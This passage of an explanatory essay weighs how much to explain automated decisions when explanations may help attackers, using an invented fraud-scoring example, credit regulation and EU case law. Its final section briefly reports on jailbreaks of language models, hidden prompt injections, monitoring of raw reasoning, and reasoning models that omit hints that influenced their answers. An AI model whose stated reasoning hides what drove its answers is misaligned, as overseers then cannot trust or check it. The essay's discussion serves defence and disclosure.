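Developers need to know what caused the model's error. The same traffic detector relied heavily on when a connection started. It gave one harmless connection a 65% chance of being malicious, but when Nadeem and colleagues moved the start time back four weeks, it gave the connection a 94% chance of being harmless. The model had partly learned when the traffic was generated. Retraining it without the start time and another misleading feature cut its balanced accuracy from 86.4% to 74.4%. Nadeem and colleagues count this as an improvement because the lost accuracy would not have lasted outside the laboratory. This kind of explanation is the most useful to an attacker, but few people need it, and most of them can already inspect the model.

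An outside auditor has to check whether the operator's explanations are true. Nadeem and colleagues warn of "fairwashing", in which a company produces fair-looking explanations for a model that isn't fair. An auditor who only reads the company's explanations can't detect this, so she needs to query or inspect the model herself, which can give her all four degrees of insight. A contract can limit leaks, as can having her work on the operator's computers.

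The public needs to judge whether the system works and whom it harms. Error rates, the kinds of data used and the share of complaints that succeed are more useful for this than an explanation of any single input. Oksuz and colleagues want operators to test a global explanation for privacy leaks before they release it, and it makes sense to test whether it would help attackers too.

Researchers have tested little of this on the people who would receive the explanations. Of the 75 security studies that Nadeem and colleagues classified, 17 did not specify who their explanations were for, and six treated the user and the designer as the same person. Only 14% of the literature they reviewed included user studies, and those had a median of eight participants.

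### A fraud detector blocks a payment

Suppose someone logs in to a customer's bank account and tries to send £900. An invented fraud detector adds up points and blocks any payment that reaches 100:

- 40 points if the customer has never paid this account before
- 35 points if the request comes from an unfamiliar phone
- 1 point for every £30 of the payment, so 30 points here
- minus 20 points if the payment reference looks like an invoice number

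This payment has no reference, so it scores 105 and the detector blocks it. The last rule is a weakness because payers can type anything they like as a reference. The model learned the rule because genuine payments to new accounts in the training data often had invoice numbers. With an invoice number, the same payment would score 85 and go through. If a thief is making the payment, that version is an adversarial example.

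| Recipient | Explanation | What a thief would learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, at once | "We have stopped your payment of £900 because it looked unusual. To release it, confirm it on the phone you normally use, or call us." | The attempt failed, and having the customer's usual phone would help |
| Customer, after an identity check | "The amount, the new account and the unfamiliar phone all made this payment look risky." | Three features that counted, but not their points or the limit |
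| Analyst | "105 points against a limit of 100: new account 40, phone 35, amount 30. Of the last 50 similar payments, 20 were fraudulent." | How the detector would score many similar payments |
| Developer | "An invoice number would have released this payment. Payers type the reference themselves and nobody checks it." | A weakness that also works on other payments |
| Auditor | The scoring rule, the developer's report, a sample of past decisions and permission to run tests | Everything |
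| Public | "Last year we stopped 40,000 payments, and 30,000 of them were genuine. We use details of the payment, the account and the device." | The kinds of data used |

The customer's second explanation is an honest attribution, because it lists everything that added to the score. But it isn't a sufficient reason in the sense of the earlier spam-filter example, since the same payment with an invoice number would have passed. A sufficient reason would have to include the missing number, which would reveal the weakness. So the bank has to choose the form of the explanation as well as its recipient.

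The table covers a payment that the detector stopped. Suppose instead that the thief finds the weakness without help and the £900 goes through. The customer asks why the bank didn't notice, and a faithful answer has to mention the invoice number. However, she most needs her money back and an admission that the detector failed, and the bank can give her both without revealing the cause. If the bank refuses to pay, someone such as an ombudsman or a court has to see the cause on her behalf.

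### When the customer may be the thief

Oksuz and colleagues separate three roles that studies often merge: the caller who requests the explanation, the data subject it concerns, and the adversary. For the blocked payment, the data subject is the account holder, but the bank doesn't know whether the caller is her or a thief with her password.

An identity check can separate genuine customers from thieves if it requires something the thieves don't have. Suppose a bank blocks 1,000 payments, 800 from genuine customers and 200 from thieves, and that 95% of the customers but only 2% of the thieves pass the check. If the bank gives the fuller explanation only after the check, 760 customers and 4 thieves receive it, instead of 800 and 200. The other 40 customers, some of whom may have lost their phones, need another way to get it, such as visiting a branch.

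The first message in the table works the same way. Everyone gets the same information, but only the real customer can easily act on it. The bank should still penalize failed attempts, for example by freezing the account after two. Otherwise hiding the limit on the amount achieves little, since every blocked or released payment gives the thief some information about it.

The check fails when the caller is the customer but a fraudster is telling her what to do, perhaps by posing as the police. She passes the check and may read him every message. An explanation of the danger she is in, such as "other customers have reported this account for fraud", would help her, rather than one of the detector. The fraudster would learn that the bank has identified his account, but nothing about how the detector scores other payments.

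Verifying identity also fails when the account holder is the fraudster, since a loan applicant who lies about his salary can still prove who he is. The bank has to check what he claims, which it can do for only some entries on the application. If it asks for payslips, it can explain the salary requirement in detail. But it can't safely reveal that the model favours people with pets, a feature it should remove anyway, because it has no good way to check how many pets an applicant has.

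In the hard case, the operator's ability to check the recipient's response to the explanation matters more than who the recipient is. If the operator can check it, a detailed explanation is fairly safe to give even to a dishonest person. Otherwise, the operator has to rely on human review, a penalty for failed attempts or a repaired model.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give reasons to people who may well want to game the model. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's minimum standard. A lender may not simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so what this report calls a flag isn't enough.

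The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the regulation. According to its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must disclose all the principal reasons, although more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", which names the factor without stating whether the period was too short or too long.

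The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing which reasons to give an applicant rejected by a scoring system. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. In this invented example, the applicant scores 50 points and needs 78.

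| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 38 | 18 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 20 | 15 | 22 | 17 |
| Age of car | 8 | 12 | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| Open loans | 17 | 18 | 1 | 17 | 0 |

The first method ranks length of residence first and the second ranks income first, so two honest lenders with the same model could send notices that list the reasons in a different order. Neither notice would include the points or the pass mark. An applicant who sees "length of residence" can guess that longer is better, so leaving out the direction protects very little when the factors are familiar, though it would protect more if the factor were a pixel. He still couldn't learn from the notice how many years he would have to claim, or whether changing that entry alone would be enough.

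The lender has to name the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if its connection to creditworthiness isn't clear to the applicant. If having too few pets were a principal reason a model refused someone, the lender would have to say so. This requirement conflicts with the advice described earlier that mentions only real improvements, at least if such advice replaced the notice. The US rule allows some gaming so that applicants can find out about bad reasons.

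The CFPB's further guidance is less settled than the rule. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists a 2022 circular on refusals by complex algorithms, in which the bureau told lenders that complexity doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists a 2023 circular in which the bureau warned lenders against picking an inaccurate reason from a sample form. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

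The CFPB didn't repeal Regulation B when it withdrew the circulars. It also didn't dispute their reasoning, as the consumer-law centre NCLC notes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The CFPB amended the regulation in 2026, with effect from 21 July. The three changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not the duty to give reasons.

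### An explanation for a €10 phone contract

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) grants a broader right, entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet then claimed that its method was a trade secret. The explanation she did receive suggested that her credit standing was very good, according to the text of the judgment on BAILII, a free legal database.

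An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed the minimum that the company should disclose, including the mathematical formula, the value the customer got for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data got the same value. To make this verifiable, the company would also have had to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. Anyone with this information could probably have calculated the effect of almost any change to an application.

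The Court of Justice held that the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and can contest the result. It also held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), one appropriate way to explain the result could be to tell her how far a change in her data "would have led to a different result".

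That is a counterfactual explanation, the kind that Sokol and Flach thought leaks the most. The Court was asking what a person can understand and use, and for this purpose a counterfactual is much better than a formula. An attacker's needs are different. A formula would give him the whole model, while one counterfactual gives him a single change that works. The bank in the fraud example could satisfy a customer with "a payment under £750 would have gone through" and never mention invoice numbers. (It's uncertain whether the GDPR right would cover a blocked payment, since it applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.)

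Under the judgment, a company that believes an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data must also give the protected information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. By the same reasoning, a blanket policy of refusing explanations for security reasons would probably fail, but the Court did not consider attacks on models.

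An operator worried about attacks could try to withhold the full explanation as a trade secret. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. The limits in a fraud detector might well meet this definition. The customer would then have to rely on an official who can see the full explanation and has the technical knowledge to question it.

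### Welfare fraud, spam and high-risk systems

The Dutch government tried to keep a model secret from the judges too. Its System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined data from several public bodies to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. When civil-rights groups sued, the state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that citizens could adapt their behaviour. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life, and the state did not appeal.

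The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim. Its objection was that the legislation made the system too hard to check, and that nothing in it made up for the missing insight. The judges themselves could not test the state's claims about how SyRI worked. This leaves the argument about adaptation standing as a reason to keep indicators from the public, but it can't justify keeping them from everybody. A confidential review by an independent body might have met part of the objection. (Whether adaptation does harm at all depends on who adapts, as research on strategic classification shows.)

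Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, whether someone is owed an explanation depends on their conduct. Article 17 requires online services that host users' content to give a statement of reasons when they remove or demote that content, or when they suspend payments or accounts. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". According to Busch's *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, the Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024.

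Basing the exception on volume makes sense, because a spammer who posts 10,000 times could otherwise collect 10,000 statements of reasons. But an honest shop that the platform mistakes for a spammer also gets no statement, which makes the mistake harder to contest. The platform could reduce this risk by telling the shop that it has applied the exception and letting a person review the decision.

The EU's AI Act has separate provisions for separate recipients, which will matter once its rules for high-risk systems apply:

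- A person whom a decision significantly affects can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86).
- The organisation that uses the system gets instructions from the provider, including known circumstances that could reduce its accuracy, robustness or security (Article 13).
- Regulators can obtain technical documentation and, under strict conditions, source code, and have to keep them confidential (Articles 74 and 78).

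Article 15 also explicitly requires providers to protect high-risk systems against adversarial examples where appropriate. The Act doesn't specify what an operator should do when an explanation would help someone create one. This question may never arise for the blocked payment, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but excludes financial fraud detection.

### What security guidance recommends

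Security professionals have long separated what a user sees from what an engineer sees. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes advice for software developers, recommends that a failed login produce the same message whether the username or the password was wrong. The details go into a log that only staff can read. OWASP similarly advises operators of AI systems to minimise the technical details that could help attackers.

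A vague message is enough at login because a customer who has mistyped her password knows what to do next. An applicant whom a bank has refused for an irrelevant reason doesn't. OWASP's advice suits the first message about the blocked payment but not credit decisions, where US law forbids such vagueness.

Developers can limit the detail they give users without hiding weaknesses from everyone. In their 2023 guidelines for secure AI development, the British and American cybersecurity agencies also advise developers to let outside researchers look for weaknesses and report them, and to inform the wider community when necessary. With ordinary software, different people often get this information at different times. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the maker fixes the flaw in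 time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix.

An operator could send an explanation of an adversarial example to the developer first and to everyone else later. But a model's weakness may have no complete fix, so the deadline for wider release could pass with every user still exposed. In that case, the developer could publish the general cause and leave out the particular inputs.

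### Refusals and reasoning in language models

Chatbots refuse requests many times a day, usually with no way to tell whether the user means harm. The user may be a nurse with a legitimate question about an overdose or someone who wants to poison a relative. A refusal that names the exact words that triggered it would help both of them rephrase, while a bare "I can't help with that" doesn't tell the nurse what help is available. A reasonable middle course is to name the subject the model won't discuss and say what help it can offer, without describing how it recognised the request.

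Some developers also withhold a model's raw reasoning, the text it writes for itself before answering. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it showed users a summary instead. OpenAI wanted to keep the reasoning unfiltered so it could monitor it for signs of manipulation, but didn't want to show users unfiltered text. It also cited competitive advantage, a reason unrelated to security. Raw reasoning could show an attacker how close a request came to success. But it may not faithfully explain the model's answer, since Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that reasoning models often fail to mention hints that influenced their answers.

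Laboratories nevertheless publish accounts of how prompts misled their own models, such as the Gemini team's paper on hidden instructions. One reason is that competitors' models tend to have the same weaknesses, so their developers need the explanation. In 2024 Anthropic described a way to get past the safety training of several companies' models, after briefing other developers in confidence and putting some protections in place. It argued that publication would speed up the search for a solution and that others would probably soon discover the technique anyway.
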